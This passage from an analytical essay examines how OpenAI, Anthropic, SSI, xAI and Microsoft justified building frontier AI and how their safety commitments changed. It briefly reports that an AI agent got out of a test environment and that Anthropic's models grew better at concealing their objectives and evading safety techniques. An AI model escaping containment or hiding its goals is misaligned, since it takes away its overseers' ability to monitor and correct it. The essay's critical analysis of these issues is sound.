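None of the four requirements is about safety. Sutskever's reasoning seems to have been that whoever leads will set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", so a careful lab must first take the lead, which is close to DeepMind's old plan. An overwhelming hardware advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that many equal agents would keep one another in check.

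The memo also put two parts of OpenAI's argument in conflict. In 2015, the lab was supposed to be trustworthy because it didn't need to earn a return. Now it needed large amounts of capital to stay at the frontier, and investors usually want a return. As the frontier became more expensive, OpenAI found it harder to keep the structure that had distinguished it from Google.

Musk raised China as a new rival the same month. On 21 July he forwarded an article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, suggesting that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit through the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware, and eventually a government project. If China would take whatever OpenAI developed, publishing it also looked less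 attractive.

The founders then fought over who would control the company, and Musk left. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, explaining that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI set out the revised argument in its Charter, first published in April 2018, according to the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI argued that to deal with AGI's effects on society, it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." This states premise 5 plainly, but the Charter gives no evidence for it. OpenAI also expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Sutskever had told Musk a version of this privately two years before.

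OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. The Charter's most original passage therefore commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

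The founding argument normally gives a lab reasons to keep going, but in this clause OpenAI named a condition for stopping. The clause also addresses the worry, in the second half of premise 6, that a new lab speeds up the race. If OpenAI dropped out when a careful rival was about to finish, that rival would have one less reason to cut its safety work short.

But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and the Charter doesn't define the term. A lab founded out of distrust of the leading lab will rarely be ready to hand over its work to that lab. DeepMind was the rival most likely to build AGI first, and seven months earlier Sutskever and Brockman had shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis. It is hard to see how they could have thought DeepMind qualified.

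The clause is also hard to apply when several labs are equally close to AGI, which is when a race would be most dangerous. It takes effect only if another project comes close before OpenAI does, so if three companies are each two years away, it doesn't clearly require anyone to stop.

If the clause worked perfectly, everyone would end up helping one project. That would look much like the single careful team DeepMind's founders had hoped for, and like the concentration of power OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent. The Charter accepts this as long as the winner has good values, but in 2015 OpenAI's founders had wanted an arrangement that depended less on the winner's values.

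### The rationale in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI still says it opposes concentrated power. Its statement *Built for broad benefit* (2026) calls the safer future "one where power is broadly distributed", which is almost what Altman told Musk in June 2015. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people.

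However, OpenAI has changed what it proposes to distribute. In 2015 it proposed to share research, code and patents. Altman now wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", mainly by giving them access to products. He calls the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry". The worry led OpenAI to adopt a strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each one.

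Wide access spreads many of the benefits and lets outsiders find problems while systems are still fairly weak. It spreads control much less, because a company that rents its AI to a billion people can still change it, withdraw it or keep a better version for itself. Altman partly recognises this when he writes that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone, but OpenAI has become one of the handful of companies it warns about.

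OpenAI has not announced an end to its promise to stop and assist, but the promise has become less prominent. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI's structure encouraged a good outcome. Altman leaves it out of the April 2026 principles, where he expects only that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Such collaboration might slow everyone down, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

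Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But it would be unwise to rely on the Charter's clause about stepping aside now. The five new principles omit it, and in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named those principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work. Altman promised in the principles to be transparent about when, how and why they change, but he didn't explain the omission.

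Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the cut to OpenAI's 2024 tax filing, which reduced the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The cut has attracted more attention than it deserves, because the 2018 Charter already stated the mission in almost those words and put its safety commitments elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of a change than the loss of a specific promise.

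OpenAI has moved towards asking for collective restraint. In November 2025, alongside its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it called for public oversight and shared standards among the leading labs, according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also wants an international body that could slow development.

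On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. They could measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

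Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They said OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent got out of a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". If so, the company has shown that it can sometimes pause without waiting for other labs. It wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

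They still argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so that argument for a counterweight still holds. The premise that AI is inevitable has weakened. In 2015 Altman chose to build AI because he thought that almost certainly nobody could stop it. If the labs can agree not to build superintelligence until they can control it, its arrival is partly their choice. Such an agreement might have been easier to reach in 2015, with fewer labs and far less money at stake, though far fewer people then believed they needed one.

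## Anthropic: safety research and example-setting at the frontier

Just as OpenAI's founders had distrusted the company that led AI research, Anthropic's founders distrusted the leaders of their own lab, OpenAI, even though it had a nonprofit parent and a Charter full of safety commitments. Seven people left OpenAI and started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least eleven people made the move, counting both founders and early staff.

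Anthropic's founders had helped develop the technology they feared. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much an AI system improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. *Core views on AI safety* adds in a footnote that the team also had a safety motive for this work. They wanted AIs that could read and write because such systems could engage with human values more easily. By 2023 they expected the computation used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, so they were unlikely to think that AI development would stop if they abstained.

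### Why not just do safety research?

Anthropic gives three reasons for starting a company in 2021 rather than a safety institute with no products or competitors. It argues that some safety research needs frontier models, that a careful lab that succeeds commercially can set norms its rivals copy, and that governments listen to the people who build the technology.

Anthropic says the need for frontier research is a major reason it exists. Its researchers think that a science moves slowly when scientists can't experiment on the thing they study, and that weaker models may never show problems such as skilled deception. Researchers also can't use weak models to test techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to prove it to people who don't want to believe it,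 and Anthropic expects that only work on large models can supply the proof.

Researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it, so paying to use another company's model would not be enough. This requirement excludes most outsiders, but a worried researcher could still have joined a lab that already had large models. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that no such lab gave safety enough priority. The founders had come to believe this about OpenAI, but *Core views* doesn't explain why DeepMind would not have been a suitable alternative.

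A good deal of Anthropic's early safety research did not need frontier models either, and an institute with a modest budget could have done some of it. Its biggest bet was mechanistic interpretability, working out what algorithms a neural network has learned. When Anthropic raised $580 million in its second large funding round, it reported that it had mathematically reverse-engineered the behaviour of small language models but had only begun to understand one kind of behaviour in large ones. It also planned to deliberately train deceptive tendencies into small models, because they are too weak to do much harm.

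The case for frontier research now looks stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Researchers could hardly have studied this behaviour in models too weak to show it. But Anthropic also warned that it relies on its models for a growing share of its safety research, which misaligned behaviour could undermine.

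Anthropic calls its plan for influencing rivals a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes it as a middle way between leaving AI to others, including authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly. The company would show that a lab can "build carefully and succeed commercially", and would get AI companies to compete on safety. Presumably customers, recruits and regulators would come to expect the careful lab's practices, and other labs would adopt them to keep up. A nonprofit could publish the same practices, but it couldn't show that a company can afford them.

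*Core views* only hints at this, remarking that developers may invest more in safety if it also makes their models more valuable. Matuschak asked in his notes whether other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why. The race to the top is a better answer for some kinds of safety than for others. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't make things up, so rivals have a reason to match a lab that sells one. Few customers would pay extra for a lab to delay its next model by six months to check it for hidden goals, so competition for customers will not produce that delay, even if it is the precaution that matters most near AGI.

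Matuschak also asked how Anthropic would relate to governments. In *Core views* the company said it hoped to give policymakers evidence about AI's effects and, if safety proved unsolvable, to sound the alarm. In 2023 it told Congress that AI could make bioweapons possible within two to three years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Legislators have some reason to take such a warning seriously when it comes from a company that sells the product, but they may also suspect the company of advertising the product's power or of wanting rules that hurt its competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of both.

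Having a government's attention can also harm a company. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the company was warning investors that its safety positions might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A research institute would have had no such government contract to lose, and probably would not have had this dispute with the Pentagon.

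Together the three parts give a reasonable answer to why Anthropic doesn't just do safety research. A research institute could have done some of the research, but it would have struggled to test its methods on the strongest models and would have had no product with which to put pressure on rivals. Anthropic adds that research alone isn't enough, because someone has to build an organisation that knows how to put new safety methods into real systems quickly. This answer still depends on the assumption that somebody else would build advanced AI anyway. The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted a passage attributed to Anthropic that describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. Kouteiheika replied that the real danger was the rich and powerful monopolising the technology, which is close to what Altman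 and Musk feared from Google in 2015.

### What changed from OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that safety work requires being at the frontier of AI development. OpenAI gave no evidence for this in its 2018 Charter, whereas Anthropic gave reasons that other researchers could examine.

The two labs also set different conditions for stopping. OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate both the models' capabilities and their safety. Anthropic's condition is more practical, because a lab can test its own model more easily than it can judge a rival's values. It also applies when several labs are level with each other, which is when OpenAI's condition is hardest to use.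 But it does not reduce the number of labs in the race, and the others can continue when one stops.

OpenAI at first offered its freedom from financial obligations as a reason to trust it, whereas Anthropic made commercial success part of its safety argument. A lab that goes bankrupt or survives on grants doesn't show others that being careful can be profitable. Because Anthropic argued this way, it never had to explain how selling products fit with being a charity. But the argument also removes a warning sign, because a company that believes its revenue makes the world safer can describe almost any profitable decision as a safety measure. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when profit has taken priority over safety.

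Anthropic has legal safeguards. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share-offering prospectus, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But the founders had just left a lab with an impressive legal structure, so they had little reason to think that structure was enough. For them, the better-actor premise depended much more on who was in charge.

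### Trust as a reason for leaving

Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a role.

The founders have been more discreet in their own publications. *Core views* does not name OpenAI or describe a quarrel. It comes closest when it says that frontier safety research needs an institution that can work with large models and also "prioritize safety", which readers could take as a criticism of OpenAI. At Anthropic's launch, Dario Amodei spoke about research goals. Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million for research into large-scale systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust", and listed GPT-3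 among the team's earlier achievements.

In November 2026, Amodei came closer to stating the principle behind the departure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that people used to talk about building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong because builders change the odds by deciding what safeguards to put on a model, how carefully to train it, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. This is premise 3, that who builds AI changes the outcome. Anyone who accepts it has to care about the character of the people making those decisions, and has to treat a leader who seems untrustworthy as a safety problem.

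The two explanations the former employees gave are hard to separate, because falling out with a boss makes it easier to believe he is dangerous, and that belief will probably lead to a falling-out. Their concern about safety may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was the less careful lab. Stronger evidence would be a specific decision that Anthropic's founders opposed for safety reasons and that later turned out badly, but their published case for the company doesn't include one.

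The founders evidently convinced their early backers. Jaan Tallinn, who had discussed AI risk with Amodei on the recorded call of 2011, led the first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had once proposed to put in charge of OpenAI's technology, also invested. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A dispute later arose over what these people believed they had been told about Anthropic's plans.

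### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

A lab that wants to study dangerous models without speeding up the race faces an awkward choice about how capable its own models should be. Anthropic wanted to avoid hastening the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also wrote that careful researchers should not end up working only with systems "far behind the frontier". These two limits still allow a wide range of capability.

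Anthropic was relatively cautious at first. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became famous. Anthropic began deploying Claude only afterwards, and explained in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

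Anthropic's founders had a chatbot before the public had seen a good one, and they let a competitor take the market. This is the best evidence that they meant what they said about racing. Nobody knew then how large that market would be, so they probably gave up more than they realised. But if, as they reasoned, the harm lies in being the first to show the world a new level of ability, a lab can release anything that others have already matched. A lab that follows this rule stays in second place, with no obvious way to take the lead.

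Anthropic did go on to lead, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses its leadership of having repeatedly given early investors, staff and others the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and subsequent models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the post complains that the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

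The public record doesn't contain a promise by Anthropic to stay behind the leading lab. Amodei's launch statement, which AI Business quoted, was about building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them. *Core views* promises only to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Anything Anthropic's leaders said in private is harder to check, and people who badly want reassurance can easily mistake a description of current policy for a commitment.

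Still, their impression was understandable. In early 2023, Anthropic was saying publicly that it kept its capabilities research to itself to avoid speeding up AI progress, and that it had held back its own chatbot. People who joined or invested on that basis could reasonably expect to be told if the policy changed. On the available evidence, Anthropic abandoned a policy, and its leaders may have let people believe it was a firmer commitment. Even if nobody broke their word, this weakens the promise in premise 6, that the lab will stay careful under pressure, because a policy offers little protection if the lab quietly drops it when it becomes expensive.

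Another of the post's arguments rests on *Core views*, in which Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario, where nobody should build very advanced AI, until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Anthropic could reply that "might be" leaves room for research, since studying strong models is how it would find out. But Anthropic also says in its prospectus that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as they get better at concealment. If so, the evidence that would justify going ahead is getting harder to collect as the models get stronger.

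In 2022 Anthropic had kept Claude private to do safety research with it, but by 2026 it was keeping a model private while using it for the kind of work that produces the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had a model that did many internal tasks noticeably better, and no current plans to release it. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Keeping such a model from the public limits misuse, but it doesn't slow the company down, and may even widen its lead. One observer told Axios that if Anthropic didn't pause internally, it would probably "reach AGI first".

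Amodei wrote in September 2026 that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He was convinced partly by AI's drastically faster progress since about that summer. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It will accept outside evaluators, but wants any other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones, and says Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

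None of the three reasons for founding Anthropic requires it to be ahead of everyone. Safety researchers need models close to the frontier, which a lab in close second place would have. A profitable lab in second place could still set an example, and governments would still listen to it. The case for leading is mostly commercial. Customers prefer the best model, and their money buys the computing power to produce the next one. This argument may be right, and a lab that refuses to compete may not stay in second place for long. But every other company in the race faces the same pressure, and Anthropic's founders had started a new lab because they thought they could handle it better.

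### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published an open statement against the company. In 2023 the Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised a well-known warning about extinction from AI, which four of Anthropic's founders, including both Amodeis, had signed.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It says Anthropic uses its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public, although the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

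In its announcement, the Center said that Anthropic was pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The first two charges fit what is publicly known of the prospectus and the company's revised safety framework. The lobbying charge depends more on interpretation, since a company will give the same reason for opposing a bill whether it finds the bill badly written or inconvenient.

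Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. His institute was formerly the Singularity Institute, which Legg had criticised before DeepMind existed. Other signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's lab xAI.

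The breadth of the list makes it harder to interpret. Soares and Verdon can't both think that Anthropic is moving too fast, but they share a dislike of one company gathering so much power while claiming to do it for everyone's good. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, admitted that the coalition disagrees "on almost everything". He said that all its members see the danger when a company "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is much the same concern that OpenAI's founders had expressed about DeepMind.

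Anthropic answered its critics in general terms, restating its founding rationale without addressing the three charges. A spokesperson told Nolan, in the article on the company's culture, that it had sought to create a race to the top and that "we remain true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and people at the centre. The rest of the answer follows Amodei's September essay almost word for word. Anthropic's best reply is probably the one Amodei had already made, that a single lab slowing down achieves little and the whole industry has to slow down together.

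Both charges dispute premise 6. The charge about weakened pledges disputes its promise that the lab will stay careful under pressure, and the charge about racing disputes its forecast that the lab's entry won't speed up development enough to cancel the gain. An earlier Center for AI Safety newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, described how weaker pledges and racing can reinforce each other. Looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives labs a reason to loosen their commitments again, which is the reverse of a race to the top.

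The accusation about amassing power only partly undermines the better-actor premise, which requires only that Anthropic be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. The signers say that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing, and they single out Anthropic because of its reputation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further when he told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Even this doesn't settle whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, though it does count against choosing to lead. If the danger comes from the most advanced system, the leading lab will be the most likely to cause a disaster, even if it takes more care than the others.

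The signers accept premise 1, that AI is dangerous, and do not dispute the inevitability premise. Two months earlier, Karpf (2026) had attacked the inevitability premise in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

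## Safe Superintelligence and later labs: changed versions of the argument

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Anthropic's founders had made selling AI part of their case for safety, but SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

### One goal and one product

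Safe Superintelligence (SSI) makes its whole public case on one short web page, where it calls itself a "straight-shot" lab "with one goal and one product". The founders wrote that superintelligence was within reach and that making it safe was the most important technical problem of the time. They said they would have no product cycles to distract them and that their business model would protect the work from "short-term commercial pressures". As i-SCOOP explains, this plan rules out the usual ways of paying for research, such as a consumer assistant or a series of earlier models.

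The page doesn't describe the danger or name a careless rival. At the launch, Sutskever told a reporter that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, rather than the moderation of offensive content that technology companies often call safety. Apart from that remark, readers had to supply the first few premises themselves, though most of them could do so by 2024.

SSI's founders had a new way to keep the promise to stay careful. DeepMind's founders had negotiated conditions with Google, and OpenAI's had set up a nonprofit board. SSI's founders tried to remove the temptation to cut corners by not launching products. A lab that finds a safety problem a week before a launch has to choose between fixing it and meeting the date, and a lab with no launches avoids that choice. It also gives its rivals nothing to copy, which should ease the worry that a new lab speeds up the race.

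But the plan still includes the launch that matters most. By then investors will have waited for years, rivals may be close behind, and the product may be worth more than anything sold before. SSI would face, all at once, the pressure it had avoided, with no practice in resisting it. DeepMind's plan to pause near AGI had the same weakness.

SSI's plan also leaves out both OpenAI's gradual releases and Anthropic's race to the top. A lab without customers can't put commercial pressure on its rivals, so its caution matters mainly if it builds superintelligence first or at about the same time as anyone else. It could still help everyone by publishing a good safety method, but it has published no research. SSI therefore depends more on winning than Anthropic does, even though it looks less competitive.

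The founders promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. If safety research is slower, they can keep this promise only by holding capabilities back. They haven't explained how they would measure whether safety is ahead, or who outside the company could check. Anthropic at least proposed to set capability levels and let outsiders test its models. The chipmaker Nvidia is one of the few outsiders known to have seen SSI's work, and it invested after getting "rare access" to it, according to NVIDIA (2026). But investors look for research that will work, and that doesn't establish that the research is safe.

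### Paying for computers without customers

Investors have paid for all of SSI's work so far. The company raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. The Verge Today's *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* reported a warning from Gross, then chief executive, that a product was probably a few years away. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) reports that SSI raised a further $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia made what both companies called a substantial investment. They didn't disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that put it at $5 billion.

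These three sums add up to $8 billion, matching the rough total in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model*. Other reports give about $7 billion. SSI has roughly 50 staff, so it has raised about $160 million per employee. The total is close to the upper limit Sutskever gave in 2017 for the cost of AGI's hardware, though SSI may not have spent much of the money yet.

So a famous enough founder can pay for computers without customers, at least for a while, but hardly anyone else could do the same. The arrangement also makes SSI depend on investors who have no obvious reason to share its fears. An early backer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed California's AI safety bill, and another, Sequoia, had also invested in OpenAI. In April 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, joined them, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in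 OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Sutskever had left Google ten years earlier to help start OpenAI as a counterweight to it. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that SSI also ran mainly on Google's chips until the Nvidia deal.

Investors like these can be patient. A firm that also owns part of OpenAI doesn't need SSI to succeed soon, and Nvidia will probably get some of its money back when SSI buys chips. But investors who accepted a $32 billion valuation expect SSI to sell something eventually. SSI's promise covers only *short-term* commercial pressure, and long-term pressure grows with every funding round. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The report names no source for this, but it would be surprising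 if no investors were pressing him.

In 2025 SSI faced its first serious commercial temptation when Meta, Facebook's owner, tried to buy it. Sutskever refused. In July Gross left to join Meta's new superintelligence group, and Sutskever became chief executive. Sutskever later said that Gross had in effect accepted the offer he himself had turned down, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

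The refusal is good evidence that Sutskever wanted more than a quick profit. Gross, one of the three founders who had promised to focus only on safe superintelligence, left after about a year for a company whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had once called the danger farfetched. Even if a lab's business model protects it from customers' demands, a rival can still hire its leaders.

### From ideas back to hardware

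Sutskever's other answer to the cost of computing is that SSI needs less computing. He gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his history of the field: an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then another age of research. He thought making models larger would still improve them but wouldn't produce another leap like those of the past decade. He saw it as a basic flaw that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases.

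He also told Patel that the gap in computing power between SSI and the large labs was smaller than it seemed. Large labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. SSI could put nearly all of its own into research, and testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computer in the world.

This is a reasonable but limited defence of a small lab. A good idea may well prove itself in a small experiment, but competing then requires running it at full size, which gives the large labs the advantage again. Eight months after the interview, SSI announced that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), the company wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Levy said that deep learning happens when "a small,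 cracked team operates a big computer".

Sutskever had been through the same shift from ideas to hardware at OpenAI, where the need for investors led to a fight over control. SSI already has investors and has avoided that fight. But if its ideas work, it will need far more hardware, and it can either go back to its investors for money or start selling something.

### Learning from use

Millions of users try things that a company's testers would never think of, including ways to misuse the system, and a lab that releases nothing can't learn from them. OpenAI and Anthropic learned from their users while their models were weak and most mistakes did little harm. Under its original plan, SSI would have no real users until it released its most dangerous system.

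SSI can learn something from other labs' failures, many of which are public, and it can let its own staff use its models. But the more original its method is, the less it can learn from the failures of ordinary chatbots. Use by fifty experts who all want the project to succeed is also a poor substitute for use by the public.

Patel pressed Sutskever on this in the interview, arguing that engineers rarely make a technology safe just by thinking hard about it in advance. Aeroplanes became safer because people flew them, found out why they crashed and fixed the causes.

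Sutskever largely agreed. He still saw merit in the straight shot, because it spares a lab the difficult trade-offs that come with competing for customers every day. But he said SSI might change its plan, because superintelligence could take a long time and because there was a lot of value in letting people see powerful AI at work. He had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. People find it hard to imagine a system much more capable than today's, so describing one to them achieves little. He expected that once people could see such a system, governments would want to act and rival companies would become much more worried about safety.

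He added that any plan, even a straight shot to superintelligence, would include a gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first. He also compared superintelligence to a very bright student who could learn any job but would have to go out into the world to learn it. If that is right, the system will keep changing after release, so SSI can't finish making it safe beforehand. The founding statement, by contrast, presents safe superintelligence as a product that a lab can complete and then hand over.

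In these remarks, Sutskever accepts much of OpenAI's case for releasing systems step by step. This doesn't commit him to the view that revenue helps safety, since SSI could show people a model without charging for it. He deserves credit for changing his mind in public and giving his reasons. But the promise to release nothing early was the only part of SSI's plan that outsiders could check. If SSI drops it, they will have only the company's word that safety is ahead of capabilities.

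### SSI at the end of 2026

In August 2026, SSI appeared to have changed its plan. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company intended to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then announced that he had access to a new model, without saying whose it was, and that its release would be the most important of the year.

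Globes reported a theory that SSI had solved continual learning. Today's models stop learning when their training ends, and they retain what users tell them later only temporarily. The rumoured model would change its own internal settings as it read. Some experts thought this would make it safer as well as more useful, because SSI would have had to find a way for it to learn without losing its restraints. But it would also be harder to test than a fixed model, because it might behave differently a month after the lab examined it.

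FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November, found that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months of existence. FutureSearch's other forecast gives an 8% chance that SSI will show anything in 2026.

SSI has therefore kept its promise not to sell for longer than a sceptic might have predicted. This is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022, because Anthropic had a working chatbot that people would have wanted, while nobody outside SSI knows whether it has ever had anything worth releasing. NVIDIA describes SSI's goal as "powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", but the public has seen no evidence that SSI has built AI that is either powerful or robustly aligned.

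### Other labs, other premises

Elon Musk, who announced xAI in July 2023, changed the better-actor premise. He said his lab would give AI a better goal, whereas earlier founders had said theirs would be more careful. He argued that a system devoted to finding the truth and understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He also thought rivals were training their models to say what was politically acceptable, and that an AI that learns to lie is dangerous.

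Honesty is desirable in an AI, and a system that reports its plans truthfully would be much easier to control. The rest of the argument is poor. People find mice interesting but still experiment on them in laboratories. A curious superintelligence might keep a few humans to study, or decide that it could learn more by using the Earth for something else. Choosing a good goal also doesn't solve misalignment.

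Musk's later testimony also counts against xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that in court in spring 2026 he said the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. Axios adds that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and produced sexual images of real people without their consent. A lab that can't prevent such failures gives little reason to trust it with harder problems, such as preventing human extinction.

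Microsoft's version of the argument narrows the premise that advanced AI is inevitable. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, soon after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. He accepted that very capable AI was coming but denied that it had to be an unlimited system acting on its own. His "humanist superintelligence" would stay under human control and work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. In December he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to run out of control. An excellent diagnostic system that can't do much else would be safer than a general one. But customers pay for general systems, and Suleyman's promise covers only his own team. Microsoft also profits from the race he declined to join, because it owns a large share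 of OpenAI.

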